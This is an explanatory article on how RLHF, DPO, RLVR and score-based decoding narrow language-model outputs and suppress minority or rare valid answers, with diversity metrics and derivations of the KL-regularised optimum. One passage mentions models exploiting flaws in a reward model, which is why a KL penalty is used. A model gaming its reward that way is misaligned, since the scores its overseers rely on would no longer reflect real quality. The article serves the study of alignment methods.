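# How optimising against a score suppresses minority and low-scoring outputs in language models

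## Scores, candidate answers and what counts as suppression

A language model is a program that takes a prompt and computes a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed given the prompt and the tokens before it. Every possible response is a candidate answer with some probability, though for most the probability is tiny. The reply a user sees is normally drawn at random from these candidates according to their probabilities.

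After a language model has learned to continue text, companies usually train it further before release to maximise a number, and they often run it with the same aim. This number, called a scoring target, may be a second model's rating of an answer, a pass on an automatic test, a place in a ranking or a count of votes. Optimising it removes much text that nobody wants. It can also remove valid answers, meaning answers that are correct, relevant or reasonable for the prompt, because they score slightly below a rival or because the model rarely produced them to begin with. Suppression is a fall in the probability of a valid answer, caused by optimising a score, to the point where users rarely or never see it.

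### One prompt, from base model to reply

*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses the example prompt "Please suggest a drink", with two acceptable candidate answers, coffee and tea. If we ignore all other drinks, a model might give coffee a probability of 60% and tea 40%.

Those shares first come from pretraining, in which developers feed the model a vast amount of text written by people and adjust the model to make that text as probable as possible. The result is the base model. If writers recommend coffee more often than tea, the base model does too, in roughly the same ratio. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues this training on a much smaller set of example answers, typically good replies to instructions. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (Korbak, 2024) cites a result in which about 1,000 examples were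 enough for a large improvement. In both stages, the model learns by imitation, and nobody scores the answers it produces.

Imitation can still narrow a model. *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) prints ten replies to "Tell me a funny joke" from a model after ordinary SFT. Four are about a chicken going to a séance, and three are the one about scientists not trusting atoms. Ten replies to one prompt are weak evidence of how common this is, but they show that repetition in a chatbot is not in itself evidence that optimising against a score caused it. The boundary between imitation and optimising against a score is also less clear than the definitions suggest, because developers sometimes choose SFT examples by their ratings, in which case a score has influenced the training data before imitation starts.

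A score enters openly with comparisons. The SFT model produces pairs of answers, people mark the one they prefer, and developers fit a reward model, which gives each answer a number r that should predict those choices. The usual link between numbers and choices is the Bradley-Terry model. For a given prompt and two answers y₁ and y₂,

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = exp(r(y₁)) / (exp(r(y₁)) + exp(r(y₂))).

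The chance that a rater picks y₁ depends only on the gap between the two rewards, which is zero for an even split and grows as raters approach unanimity. If 51% of raters choose coffee, the gap is the natural logarithm of 51/49, or about 0.04; if 90% choose it, the gap is about 2.2. The reward model can therefore represent a near tie accurately, and at this stage the preference for tea has not been suppressed.

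The minority answer can lose all its probability in the next step, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The model generates answers, the reward model rates them, and training makes the highly rated ones more probable. If only reward counted, the model would do best by saying coffee every time, since the average reward is highest when all the probability is on the top answer, however small its lead. Xiao and colleagues make this point with the same 51 to 49 split, and use the term "preference collapse" for the extreme case in which a tuned model virtually disregards minority preferences. Korbak calls the same endpoint "distribution collapse" and adds that neither a perfect reward function nor perfect exploration of all possible texts would prevent it.

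Two quantities help to describe what happens to tea. Entropy measures how spread out a model's answers are:

H = −Σ p(y) log p(y),

where the sum runs over all candidate answers. With natural logarithms, the 60/40 model has an entropy of 0.67, a 90/10 model has 0.33, and a model that always says coffee has zero. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the tuned model π has moved from a reference model π_ref, which is usually the model as it stood after SFT:

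KL = Σ π(y) [log π(y) − log π_ref(y)].

RLHF normally maximises the average reward minus β times this divergence, so a larger β penalises differences from the reference more heavily. Going from 60/40 to 90/10 subtracts 0.23β, and always answering coffee subtracts 0.51β. Developers introduced the penalty mainly to stop the model from exploiting flaws in the reward model, not to protect tea. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) report in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that models trained without it often drift into nonsensical text.

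A strong KL penalty holds the model close to its reference, so it preserves whatever variety the reference had, which may not be much after a repetitive round of SFT. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) says at one point that overly strong KL penalties cause collapse onto a few answers, but a theorem in the same survey, which derives collapse from having no penalty at all, is the better guide.

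Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on the same pairs of preferred and rejected answers, but without a separate reward model. Its reward is β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)), which measures how much more probable an answer is under the model being trained than under the reference model. Training widens the gap in this reward between the preferred answer and the rejected one, so the comparisons exert the same kind of pressure as a reward model's ratings. The KL penalty is only implicit, and Raheja and Pochhi point out that it holds at the optimum but does not restrain the model on the way there.

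In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the score comes from an automatic check, such as a matching final answer or a passed software test. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) credits the model Tülu 3 with bringing the method to instruction-following models. Two correct solutions to an equation get the same score regardless of how many people would prefer one of them, so a correct solution isn't penalised for being unpopular. It can still be lost, because training can only reward solutions that the model happens to produce.

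Current systems combine these methods. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an openly documented family of models, describes SFT, then DPO, then RLVR. According to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), the final stage for these models has no KL penalty, and some experimental variants go straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) notes that the Olmo team also discarded prompts that the model already answered correctly too often, because it could learn too little from them.

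After training, the model still only supplies probabilities, and a procedure called decoding turns them into a reply. A temperature setting below 1 shifts the draw towards the most probable answers. Scores can also be used at this stage. A filter throws out unacceptable samples and draws again; best-of-n draws n answers and returns the one with the highest rating; a reranker reorders a list; a vote returns the most frequent answer. None of this changes the model, but it can drastically change what users see. If the 60/40 model answers 101 times and a majority vote decides, the reply is coffee in about 98% of cases.

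### Three ways to be less favoured

In this example, tea is a minority answer because it is valid but fewer raters prefer it. Disagreement among raters is normal. Casper and colleagues cite earlier projects in which annotators agreed with each other, or with researchers, 63% to 77% of the time. They object that current methods treat these differences as noise, so the majority's preference prevails and under-represented groups may be disadvantaged.

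A rare answer is one that the model gave a low probability before any optimisation, and people may like it or not. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses the prompt "Tell me a joke about coffee" as an example. A joke about the chemistry of roasting might please everyone who hears it and still come up once in ten thousand draws. The reference model then puts the joke at a disadvantage in two ways, because reinforcement learning starts from that model's answers and the KL penalty measures departures from them.

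The scorer may also underrate an answer by mistake. Zhang and colleagues argue that human raters favour familiar text even when two answers are equally correct, which they call typicality bias. This matters for coffee jokes because many are about equally funny, so a slight preference for the familiar decides their ranking. Comparisons can also mislead without this bias. Casper and colleagues construct a case in which raters always see option A as worth 1, but see option B as worth 10 in 40% of cases and overlook its value in the other 60%. B loses most comparisons, though on average it is worth four times as much as A.

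The same answer can fall into all three categories. The roasting joke may be rare in the base model, underrated because raters are unfamiliar with it, and chosen by only a minority. The categories still need to be kept apart, because a remedy for one may do nothing for another. A more accurate reward model would help the underrated joke but not tea, whose score was already correct. Xiao and colleagues stress that the bias they derive persists even when the reward model represents human preferences perfectly. Recruiting more varied raters would also do little for an answer that the model never generates for them to compare.

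### Wanted and unwanted narrowing

A base model also assigns probability to insults, invented facts and people's private details, since all of these occur in its training text. Later training is meant to remove them. A model that stops producing them becomes less varied, but this loss of variety is acceptable.

Casper and colleagues therefore write that collapse can be beneficial or harmful depending on the case. If a model is 90% sure that the answer to a question is yes, it is better for it to reply "probably" every time than to say "yes" nine times in ten and "no" the tenth time. The lost spread was an awkward way of expressing doubt. Other preferences are about the spread itself. Their example is gender balance, which can be judged across a thousand stories about doctors but not in a single one. Xiao and colleagues give a commercial example, in which a restaurant chain asks a model whether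 to add a vegan dish or a spicy meat dish. The chain needs to know whether customers split 90 to 10 or 20 to 80, so a model that only names the more popular dish is of little use.

Korbak argues that a full range of answers can be useful even for tasks such as translation or summarising a document, where he grants there is a case for wanting only the single best output. The range, he says, still carries information about how uncertain the model is. He adds that the single most probable output is often poor, and that methods that look at the whole distribution can improve on it.

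Unwanted narrowing is also hard to notice in a single conversation. Each person who asks for a coffee joke gets a decent one, and only someone who reads hundreds of replies sees that it is always the same joke. The web page *Generative AI mode collapse* gives this as a reason the problem persists, because tuning visibly improves the default reply while the loss shows up only across many outputs. Diversity measures are meant to catch the loss, but they fall whether the model stops producing nonsense or stops producing valid jokes. To tell which has happened, someone has to check whether the missing answers were valid.

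### Where the term comes from, and what evidence there is

"Mode collapse" was first used for a fault in image generators called generative adversarial networks. *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) describes generators that turn many different inputs into the same picture, or into several views of the same dog. The modes are the peaks of a distribution, and a generator with this fault reproduces only some of them. Conjecture's *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022) applied the term to tuned language models. It reports that OpenAI's text-davinci-002 gave nearly identical replies to "are bugs real?" and chose 97 disproportionately often when asked for a random number up to 100.

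The post originally attributed the collapse to RLHF. Its author added a correction at the top after learning that text-davinci-002 had not gone through RLHF. A follow-up, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, explains that OpenAI had fine-tuned the model on highly rated samples, and reports more collapse in it than in RLHF models. So in the best-known early case, the model was trained to imitate answers selected by their ratings. Another early report, *ChatGPT is fun, but it is not funny!* (2023), found that 25 jokes made up about 90% of those ChatGPT told, and that the top four made up more than half. Without the same count for the base model and the stages in between, the study cannot show which step caused the repetition.

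Researchers have since studied the question in several ways. Mathematical results show what follows if training reaches the exact optimum of a stated objective, which real training may not do. Audits of preference data and reward models can reveal that a scorer gives valid answers low scores, but not how much less often a model trained on those scores will produce them. The strongest evidence about causes comes from experiments that compare a model before and after a training stage. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* makes this comparison across 13 Olmo 3 checkpoints, all from one base model, though only at the modest size of 7 billion parameters. Selection experiments keep the model fixed and vary only the rule that picks the reply, so any loss must come from the rule.

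Measurements of released models and their users come closest to what people encounter, but they provide the weakest evidence about causes because companies rarely publish the intermediate stages of training. Attempts to restore missing answers help show whether the model has lost them or is only unlikely to produce them. If changing the prompt brings back the missing coffee jokes, the model could produce them all along.

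## How loss of diversity is measured

In most experiments on this subject, researchers send a model the same prompt several times, collect the replies and reduce them to a number. Suppose a model is asked sixteen times for a joke about coffee and gives joke A 12 times, joke B 3 times and joke C once. This set is less varied than sixteen different jokes and more varied than sixteen copies of A. Measures of diversity place it at different points between the two, largely because they use different criteria for whether two answers are different.

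### Words, meanings and effective answers

The cheapest measures count word sequences. Expectation-adjusted distinct n-grams (EAD) takes every run of n tokens in the set, counts the distinct ones, U, and divides by the number one would expect if all T runs came at random from a vocabulary of V items:

EAD = U / (V [1 − ((V − 1)/V)^T]).

The denominator adjusts for length, since longer texts contain more distinct runs. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* averages the result over run lengths of one to five tokens. EAD measures only wording, so twelve differently phrased versions of joke A get a high score even though they are all the same joke. On story prompts, Olmo 3's EAD rose from 0.23 to 0.80 after training, while the stories became more similar in meaning.

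To compare meanings, researchers use a separate model to turn each answer into an embedding, a long list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. The usual measure is the mean cosine distance over all pairs of answers, which is zero when all the embeddings are identical. If copies of a joke have distance 0 and different jokes have distance 1, the example set scores 0.43, because 51 of its 120 pairs differ. The mean is easy to understand, but it can score a repetitive set above a more varied one. Eight copies each of two unrelated jokes score 0.53, while sixteen different jokes that all lie 0.5 apart score 0.50.

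In *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026) tested 21 such measures on collections that varied in one property at a time: the number of topics, how evenly items were spread across them, or how far apart the topics were. They advise against the mean distance, which several other measures beat on all three properties. For general use they recommend Graph Entropy first, which is calculated from a network built over the embeddings, and the Vendi score second. Results varied with the embedding model, and a model that captured style instead of meaning was useless for detecting differences in topic. Each collection held 10,000 items, so the ranking may not hold for a set of sixteen chatbot replies.

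Natural language inference (NLI) models classify whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. For each pair of answers, the NLI measure subtracts the probability of contradiction from that of implication and averages the result over both directions. The score is 1 minus the mean over all pairs. A score near 0 means that the answers imply one another, a score of 1 that they are unrelated, and a higher score that they contradict one another on balance. The measure can distinguish "yes" from "no" even when the two answers share nearly all their words. But it can't distinguish a real range of opinions from muddled output, since either may produce a high score. The Olmo study also matches sentences by their position, so two answers that make the same points in a different order may be scored as unrelated.

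A count of effective answers is easier to interpret. Ecologists use a family of such counts, called Hill numbers, for species. If pᵢ is the share of answers of kind i, the Hill number of order q is

(Σ pᵢ^q)^(1/(1−q)).

The Hill number is the number of equally common kinds that would be just as diverse as the observed set. At order 0, it counts the kinds. At order 1, defined as a limit, it is the exponential of the entropy. The joke set has an entropy of 0.70 nats, which gives 2.0 effective answers. At order 2, it is 1/Σpᵢ², where pᵢ is the proportion of outputs of kind i. At infinite order, it depends only on the proportion of the most common kind.

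| Copies of A, B, C | Order 0 | Order 1 | Order 2 | Infinite order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 1 | 3 | 2.0 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| 13, 3, 0 | 2 | 1.6 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| 16, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Losing joke C reduces the order-0 count by a third but the infinite-order count by less than a tenth. Low-order counts are therefore better for detecting the suppression of rare answers, though they are also the hardest to estimate from a few samples.

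Hill numbers require someone to sort the answers into kinds first. *The Vendi Score* (2022) avoids this by using a table K of the similarities between all n answers. It takes the eigenvalues λ of K/n, which add up to 1 like shares, and computes exp(−Σ λ log λ). If the three jokes are completely dissimilar, the score is again 2.0. If the embedding model gives A and B a similarity of 0.8, the score drops to about 1.6. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) extends the method to the other orders of Hill number. Since the Vendi score and the mean distance often use the same embeddings, their agreement is not independent confirmation.

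### What sixteen samples can miss

An answer with a probability of 2% is missing from 72% (0.98¹⁶) of sets of sixteen samples, so its absence from one set doesn't prove that it was suppressed. A 95% chance of seeing it at least once requires 149 samples, or about 30,000 for an answer that comes up once in ten thousand. Entropy estimates from small samples also tend to be too low, as Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) point out in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*.

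Using many prompts makes suppression easier to detect. Suppose each of 500 prompts has one valid answer that the model gives 2% of the time, and training cuts that to 0.2%. With sixteen samples per prompt, the number of prompts on which the answer appears at least once should fall from about 138 to about 16. That would be good evidence of suppression overall, though it wouldn't show which particular answers had been suppressed. Researchers with access to the model's probabilities can compute the chance of a given text directly, but to get the chance of a given joke, they would have to add up the probabilities of all its possible wordings.

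For tasks with an automatic check, pass@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If n samples contain c correct ones, the unbiased estimate is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the share of all k-answer subsets that contain no correct answer. With one correct answer in sixteen, pass@8 comes to 0.50. The tempting shortcut of putting the observed success rate into 1 − (1 − 1/16)⁸ gives 0.40, and on average it is too low.

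Pass@k, the share of problems solved in at least one of k attempts, can reveal a loss of diversity that doesn't show up in average accuracy. If one model always solves the same half of a set of problems and another solves every problem half the time, both have an accuracy of 50%, but pass@16 is 50% for the first and almost 100% for the second. Pass@k is only an indirect measure of diversity, because sixteen copies of one correct proof score as well as sixteen different proofs. Lucky guesses also raise the score, and random guessing on a question with four options gives a pass@16 of 99%.

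### Within prompts, across prompts and across models

Sampling one prompt repeatedly measures within-prompt diversity, while comparing answers to different prompts measures across-prompt diversity. One can change without the other. For example, a model may tell the same joke every time it is asked for one about coffee, but a different joke when asked about trains. Another model may tell many jokes about each topic, all set in the same bar with the same bartender.

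Across-model diversity is how much the outputs of several models differ on the same prompt. If two companies' chatbots each tell only one coffee joke, users of either one see no variety, but the public still hears two jokes unless the chatbots tell the same one. The Olmo study cites Kirk and colleagues as finding that outputs narrow both within and across prompts after RLHF, and Jiang and colleagues as finding similar outputs across model families. Its own measures work within prompts, so they can't show whether the models' answers have also converged with those of other companies' models.

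### Counting only valid answers

Random tokens would score higher than any chatbot on many of these measures. *Benchmarking Linguistic Diversity of Large Language Models* (2024) therefore requires texts to meet a basic standard of quality before their variety of meaning is measured. Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, build the standard into the measure. Their metric, effective semantic diversity, is the number of valid answers with different meanings divided by the total number sampled.

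Programs suit this approach because a computer can run them. Shypula and colleagues sampled 32 programs for each of 108 open-ended programming tasks from Llama models at different stages of training. A program was valid if it ran without errors and returned a value on every test input, and two programs had the same meaning if all their outputs matched. By embedding distance alone, the Llama 3.1 base model looked the most varied, though very few of its programs ran. On effective diversity, which counts only differences in meaning among valid programs, the models tuned on preferences by DPO or reinforcement learning scored higher than the base and SFT models.

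Among valid programs, the preference-tuned models generally produced more repetition than the SFT models, but they wrote so many more valid programs that the number of different ones still went up. That total matters to someone who wants as many usable ideas as possible from 32 draws. The comparison among valid programs matters more for studying suppression, because a model can produce more valid programs overall while no longer producing some kinds it used to write.

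The share of valid samples that are distinct falls as the number of valid samples grows, so it can differ between models with identical variety. If two models choose evenly among the same ten valid programs, and one returns 8 valid samples and the other 28, on average 71% of the smaller sample would be distinct but only 34% of the larger. Shypula and colleagues avoid this problem by scoring the share of pairs that differ. However, their printed formula for programs also wrongly counts a working program and a broken one as a differing pair, so sixteen copies of one working program and sixteen broken ones would score 0.52. If their code follows the formula, some of the diversity they report is only a mixture of working and broken programs.

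The Olmo study uses a simpler method for six tasks with checkable answers. It computes the mean embedding distance between all sixteen answers, then between the correct ones if there are at least two. If training lowers the first distance but not the second, the lost variety consisted of mistakes. The fall among correct answers ranged from under 10% of the overall fall on one coding benchmark to 83% on a test of instruction following.

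Jokes and stories have no such check. For stories, Shypula and colleagues used a language model to judge both quality and similarity, so good answers can again be underrated. If the model favours familiar stories, the variety among good but unusual ones counts for less.

### Why scores for single answers miss collapse

Quality scores can't replace measures of diversity. A typical benchmark grades each answer separately and takes the average, Σ p(y)s(y), where p(y) is the model's probability of giving answer y and s(y) is the grade. If jokes A, B and C all deserve 8 out of 10, a model gets 8 whether it tells all three or only A. If A deserves 8.1, a model that tells only A scores higher. Comparing single answers from two models has the same weakness. A judging model preferred the trained Olmo 3 models' stories to the base model's in over 97% of comparisons, although their semantic variety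 had fallen by 63%.

*Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) uses its title term for failures that leave every metric in use looking normal. It cites a case from Pandey in which accuracy stayed between 0.86 and 0.88 over five evaluations while output diversity fell by a factor of 6.5. The evidence is thin, since this is a single case reported second-hand, but an average score can stay steady while diversity falls whether or not this case is accurate. Bajaj distinguishes failures that no available signal could reveal from failures for which nobody installed the right monitor. Collapse is usually the second kind, because it can be detected by comparing the available answers with one another.

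### How much diversity is too little?

Judging whether a model's answers have too little diversity requires a standard, which depends on the task. An effective number of two answers may be too low when the model is asked for a joke but too high when it is asked for a sum. Many training experiments use the base model as the standard, but the spread of its answers includes errors and reflects whatever text its developers collected. For an opinion question, the answers of real respondents are a better target.

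Given a target distribution p, researchers can measure how far the model's distribution q is from it. Total variation, ½Σ|p(y) − q(y)|, is the share of probability that would have to move to make the two equal. If people told jokes A, B and C in the proportions 50, 30 and 20%, the example set would be 0.25 away. The KL divergence from target to model becomes infinite if the model never gives an answer that people do give. This makes it very sensitive to suppression but hard to estimate. The Jensen-Shannon divergence stays finite because it compares each distribution with the average of the two. These distances can also detect errors that do not change a diversity score. If C appeared twelve times and A once, there would still be 2.0 effective answers, but the total variation would rise to 0.55.

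Skobelev and colleagues compare a model's diversity with a target's through collisions, the probability that two independent answers match. They divide the model's collision probability by the target's to get a ratio R. An R of 2 means that the model offers half as many effective choices as the target, and an R below 1 means that it is too diverse. For a fitted model and a single next token, they show that the average ratio is

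E[R] = 1 + (variance + squared bias + 2Σ p(a)b(a)) / Σ p(a)²,

where b(a) is the average error in the probability of token a. Variance and squared bias always push towards repetition. If the true split is 50/50 and training on limited data gives 60/40 in one run and 40/60 in the next, the errors cancel on average, but each model repeats itself 52% of the time instead of 50%. The last term can be negative when a model spreads probability over tokens that the target rarely uses, and it can outweigh the other two.

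In a test on artificial languages with known probabilities, 10,000 small models were trained for each language. Models that started from random settings were too diverse when trained on the least data and too repetitive when trained on most of the larger amounts.

They then fine-tuned four instruction-tuned models, each with at most 4 billion parameters, on answers from three large opinion surveys. Each prompt described a person's demographic group and asked a survey question, and the target was the spread of answers from at least 60 real respondents in that group. Before this training, three of the models had median ratios between 1.61 and 2.92, while Qwen3.5-2B's were between 0.99 and 1.10. Training on a small amount of data made Qwen3.5-2B worse, and its ratio reached 2.22 on one survey. With more than roughly 3,000 examples, every model was within 10% of the human level on every survey.

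Qwen3.5-2B also shows why a good ratio is not enough. Before training, it had almost exactly the human amount of diversity but gave answers in the wrong proportions. No model started with a median total variation below 0.318 on any survey. After training on all the data, the medians were between 0.057 and 0.109.

The clearest cases of excess diversity came from programming. Skobelev and colleagues compared the structural diversity of generated programs with that of accepted human solutions. Before fine-tuning, the median ratios were 1.04 and 1.64 for the two Gemma models and 0.74 and 0.84 for the two Qwen models. Fine-tuning on human solutions brought all four to between 0.92 and 1.00. The low Qwen figures are uncertain because they cover only outputs that Python could parse, 43% of one model's samples and 14% of the other's. The models also ran with different default settings.

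The study supports only the conclusion that imitation doesn't always make a model too repetitive, and that enough examples from the target can correct an error in either direction. Skobelev and colleagues did not train any model against a reward. They note that the best possible model under a reward objective may differ from the human distribution, so a gap could remain however much data developers collect.

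## What the mathematics predicts for less-favoured answers

A reward objective has its own ideal distribution of answers, which need not resemble the human one and can be derived in a few lines of algebra in simple cases. Without a penalty, the ideal is to give the top-scoring answer every time, so a 51 to 49 preference for coffee over tea becomes 100 to 0, just as a 90 to 10 preference would. Xiao and colleagues call this result almost trivial, but it means that if a model still sometimes answers "tea" after training, the cause is something other than the reward.

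If coffee and tea have exactly the same reward, however, every mixture of the two answers has the same average reward, so the objective favours neither.

### The optimum under a KL penalty

With the usual penalty, training maximises

J(π) = Σ π(y)R(y) − β Σ π(y) log(π(y)/π_ref(y)),

where R(y) is the reward for answer y. At the maximum, moving a little probability from one answer to another can't raise J. The marginal value of probability, R(y) − β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) − β, must therefore be the same for every answer. Solving for π gives

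π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(R(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting this back into the objective gives J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π‖π*), which is highest when π equals π*. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, conclude that this kind of training is a way of matching a target distribution, so the first thing to check is whether the target itself is diverse.

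Z is a sum over every possible text, which nobody can compute, but it cancels when we compare two answers:

log(π*(y₁)/π*(y₂)) = log(π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂)) + (R(y₁) − R(y₂))/β.

For rewards that follow the Bradley-Terry model, the exponential of the reward gap is simply the odds among raters. The formula then becomes

final odds = reference odds × (rater odds)^(1/β).

If the reference model is evenly divided between coffee and tea, the optimum gives tea the following shares.

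| Raters who prefer tea | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49% | 49% | 40% | 1.8% |
| 40% | 40% | 1.7% | 1 in 4 × 10¹⁷ |
| 10% | 10% | 1 in 3.5 billion | 1 in 3 × 10⁹⁵ |

At β = 1, the model reproduces the raters' split. At β = 0.01, it raises the raters' odds to the hundredth power, so a split of 51 to 49 becomes 98 to 2. Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β, so whether a given β is weak or strong depends on the scale of the rewards.

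### Near ties, exact ties and the value of β

GX-Chen and colleagues use the ratio formula to work out when an optimum can be diverse. If two answers are equally likely under the reference model, the ratio of their probabilities after optimisation grows exponentially with the gap in their rewards. With a gap of 0.1 and β = 0.001, which they describe as a common setting, the better answer is more than 10⁴³ times as likely as the other. They also trained a toy distribution over 100 tokens. With a low β, it collapsed onto the token with the highest reward. A high β spread the probability over more of the good tokens, though still unevenly, but also gave more of it to the bad ones.

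An automatic check gives two correct answers the same reward, so the optimal policy produces them in the same ratio as the reference model, whatever the penalty weight β. If a model writes one correct proof 15 times as often as another before training, it should still do so afterwards. GX-Chen and colleagues stress that weakening the penalty does not make the rarer proof more common relative to the other.

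The rarer proof still becomes more likely in absolute terms. Suppose the reference model writes the common proof 30% of the time, the rare one 2% of the time and wrong proofs the remaining 68%. With a small β, the wrong proofs almost vanish. The common proof rises to about 94% and the rare one to about 6%, roughly three times its original probability. More generally, an answer with the highest available reward never loses probability at this optimum, because no other answer has a larger multiplier.

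GX-Chen and colleagues still count this as collapse, since they call a distribution multimodal only if every high-reward answer has a high probability. That standard is reasonable for someone who wants variety, but no correct answer has become less likely. If a model trained on a pass-or-fail check does lose correct answers, the formula for the optimum can't explain the loss.

When the rarer answer has the higher reward, the two terms of the log-ratio pull in opposite directions. They cancel at

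β = (R(y₂) − R(y₁)) / (log π_ref(y₁) − log π_ref(y₂)).

In another toy example, one group of answers had a reward of 0.75 and a second had a reward of 1.0, but the reference model made the first about 6.7 times as likely. The ratio formula predicts that answers from the two groups become equally likely at β ≈ 0.13, and in the simulation the preference switched from the first group to the second between β = 0.15 and 0.10. The balance is sensitive to β. By the formula, a higher-scoring answer is 0.8 times as likely as a lower-scoring one at β = 0.15, 1.8 times as likely at 0.10 and about ten billion times as likely at 0.01.

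Different pairs of answers generally need different values of β, so no single value can balance them all. If the rarer answer in a pair also scores lower, as with an unpopular opinion that the reference model seldom gives, no positive β balances the pair. GX-Chen and colleagues propose adjusting the rewards instead, to cancel differences in reference probability among good answers.

### A perfect reward model with a lopsided reference

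On questions of taste or opinion, Xiao and colleagues instead want the model to give each answer as often as raters prefer it, which they call preference matching. They don't ask for this where there is a single correct answer.

With two answers and β = 1, the optimised model's odds are the reference odds times the rater odds. Suppose raters prefer coffee by 60 to 40, and the reference model says coffee 70% of the time. The optimised model's odds of saying coffee are then 7/3 × 3/2 = 3.5, or about 78 to 22, which is more lopsided than both the raters and the reference model. No other β would produce a 60 to 40 split, because even an infinitely strong penalty leaves it at 70 to 30. If the reference model favours tea by 70 to 30 instead, the optimised model says coffee 39% of the time, so the majority's choice becomes the less common reply. The reward model is accurate in both cases. At β =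 1, the optimum matches the raters only if the reference model is evenly divided.

The effect is largest when the reference model strongly favours one answer. If it gives one answer 99% of the time and a second answer 1%, and nine in ten raters prefer the second, the second answer still appears in only about 8% of replies at β = 1. If raters are evenly divided, it stays at 1%. In the limiting case, which Xiao and colleagues call preference collapse, an answer with a reference probability of 0 stays at 0 whatever its reward.

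This kind of collapse has a different cause from the one in the table. A strong penalty preserves an imbalance already in the reference model, whereas a weak one lets a small reward gap dominate. In this example, lowering β to 0.1 would raise the popular answer's probability to almost 1.

To see how unevenly real reference models divide probability between responses, Xiao and colleagues drew pairs of responses from two small models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. In many pairs, the reference model gave nearly all the probability to one response, while the reward model's preferences were much more even. The researchers are unsure of the cause but suspect differences in length. Ten extra tokens with an average probability of one half make a text about a thousand times less likely.

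If length is the explanation, these measurements provide little evidence about whether opinions are suppressed. A short reply recommending coffee may be a thousand times as likely as a particular long reply recommending tea, even if the model recommends both drinks equally often. The ratio formula also applies to each drink's total probability if all wordings of the same recommendation have the same reward.

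### Changing the penalty

Several researchers have tried to preserve variety by using a different divergence. The KL divergence in the objective above averages over the tuned model's answers and goes by the name of reverse KL. Forward KL averages over the reference model's answers:

Σ π_ref(y) log(π_ref(y)/π(y)).

Because it becomes infinite if the tuned model completely drops one of those answers, textbooks describe forward KL as "mass covering" and reverse KL as "mode seeking". GX-Chen and colleagues point out that this contrast applies when the fitted distribution is too simple for its target, as when someone fits a single bell curve to data with two peaks. A flexible enough model can reproduce both peaks under either divergence. The shape of the optimum then matters more than the reputation of the penalty, and with forward KL the optimum is

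π*(y) = β π_ref(y) / (Λ − R(y)),

where the constant Λ is larger than the highest reward and makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Two answers with the same reward have the same denominator, so they again keep their reference ratio. When rewards differ, forward KL suppresses the lower-scoring answer less than reverse KL does. With an even reference and raters split 51 to 49, tea's probability at β = 0.01 is 11% under forward KL and 1.8% under reverse KL. At β = 0.001, it is 1.2% under forward KL and about 4 parts in 10¹⁸ under reverse KL. GX-Chen and colleagues say that coverage depends mainly on factors other than the type of KL, which understates the difference in this example. Still, even under forward KL, tea's probability is far below the 49% of raters who prefer it.

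They also prove that training with a forward KL penalty differs from fitting a fixed target by forward KL, so the textbook intuition doesn't necessarily apply. Fitting π* by forward KL means imitating samples drawn from π*. Methods that imitate only high-scoring samples can be seen as approximating this. If π* is narrow, a model that imitates it faithfully will also be narrow.

Xiao and colleagues extend the point to f-divergences, a broad family that includes both kinds of KL. At an optimum where every answer keeps some probability, it has the form

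π*(y) = π_ref(y) g((R(y) − λ)/β),

where g is an increasing function that depends on the divergence and λ is a normalising constant. (Their printed formula omits λ, which changes the numbers but not the argument.) The reference probability is still a factor, so the reference model's imbalance carries over. Most of these penalties do worse than reverse KL in one respect, because they fail to reproduce the raters' odds even with an even reference and β = 1. The remedy that Xiao and colleagues derive replaces the penalty with an entropy bonus.

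### What can happen before the optimum

Training may not end at the optimum. GX-Chen and colleagues asked the model Qwen2.5-3B to pick 1 or 2 at random and rewarded either number equally, provided the format was right. At the optimum, the two numbers would keep their original ratio. However, all but one of the runs with an ordinary KL penalty collapsed to a single number. Most of these settled on 1, which the base model already favoured, and the rest on 2, so they can't all have reached the same optimum.

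Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, offer a possible explanation. They simplify the model until it has one adjustable number, called a logit, for each complete answer. A softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, and training follows the exact gradient of the average reward. Each logit then changes at a rate of pᵢaᵢ, where pᵢ is the answer's current probability and aᵢ is its advantage, meaning its reward minus the current average. For any two answers,

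d/dt log(pᵢ/pⱼ) = pᵢaᵢ − pⱼaⱼ.

Two correct answers have the same advantage, but the more common one receives a larger update because its advantage is multiplied by its probability. The difference between the updates can grow as that answer becomes more common.

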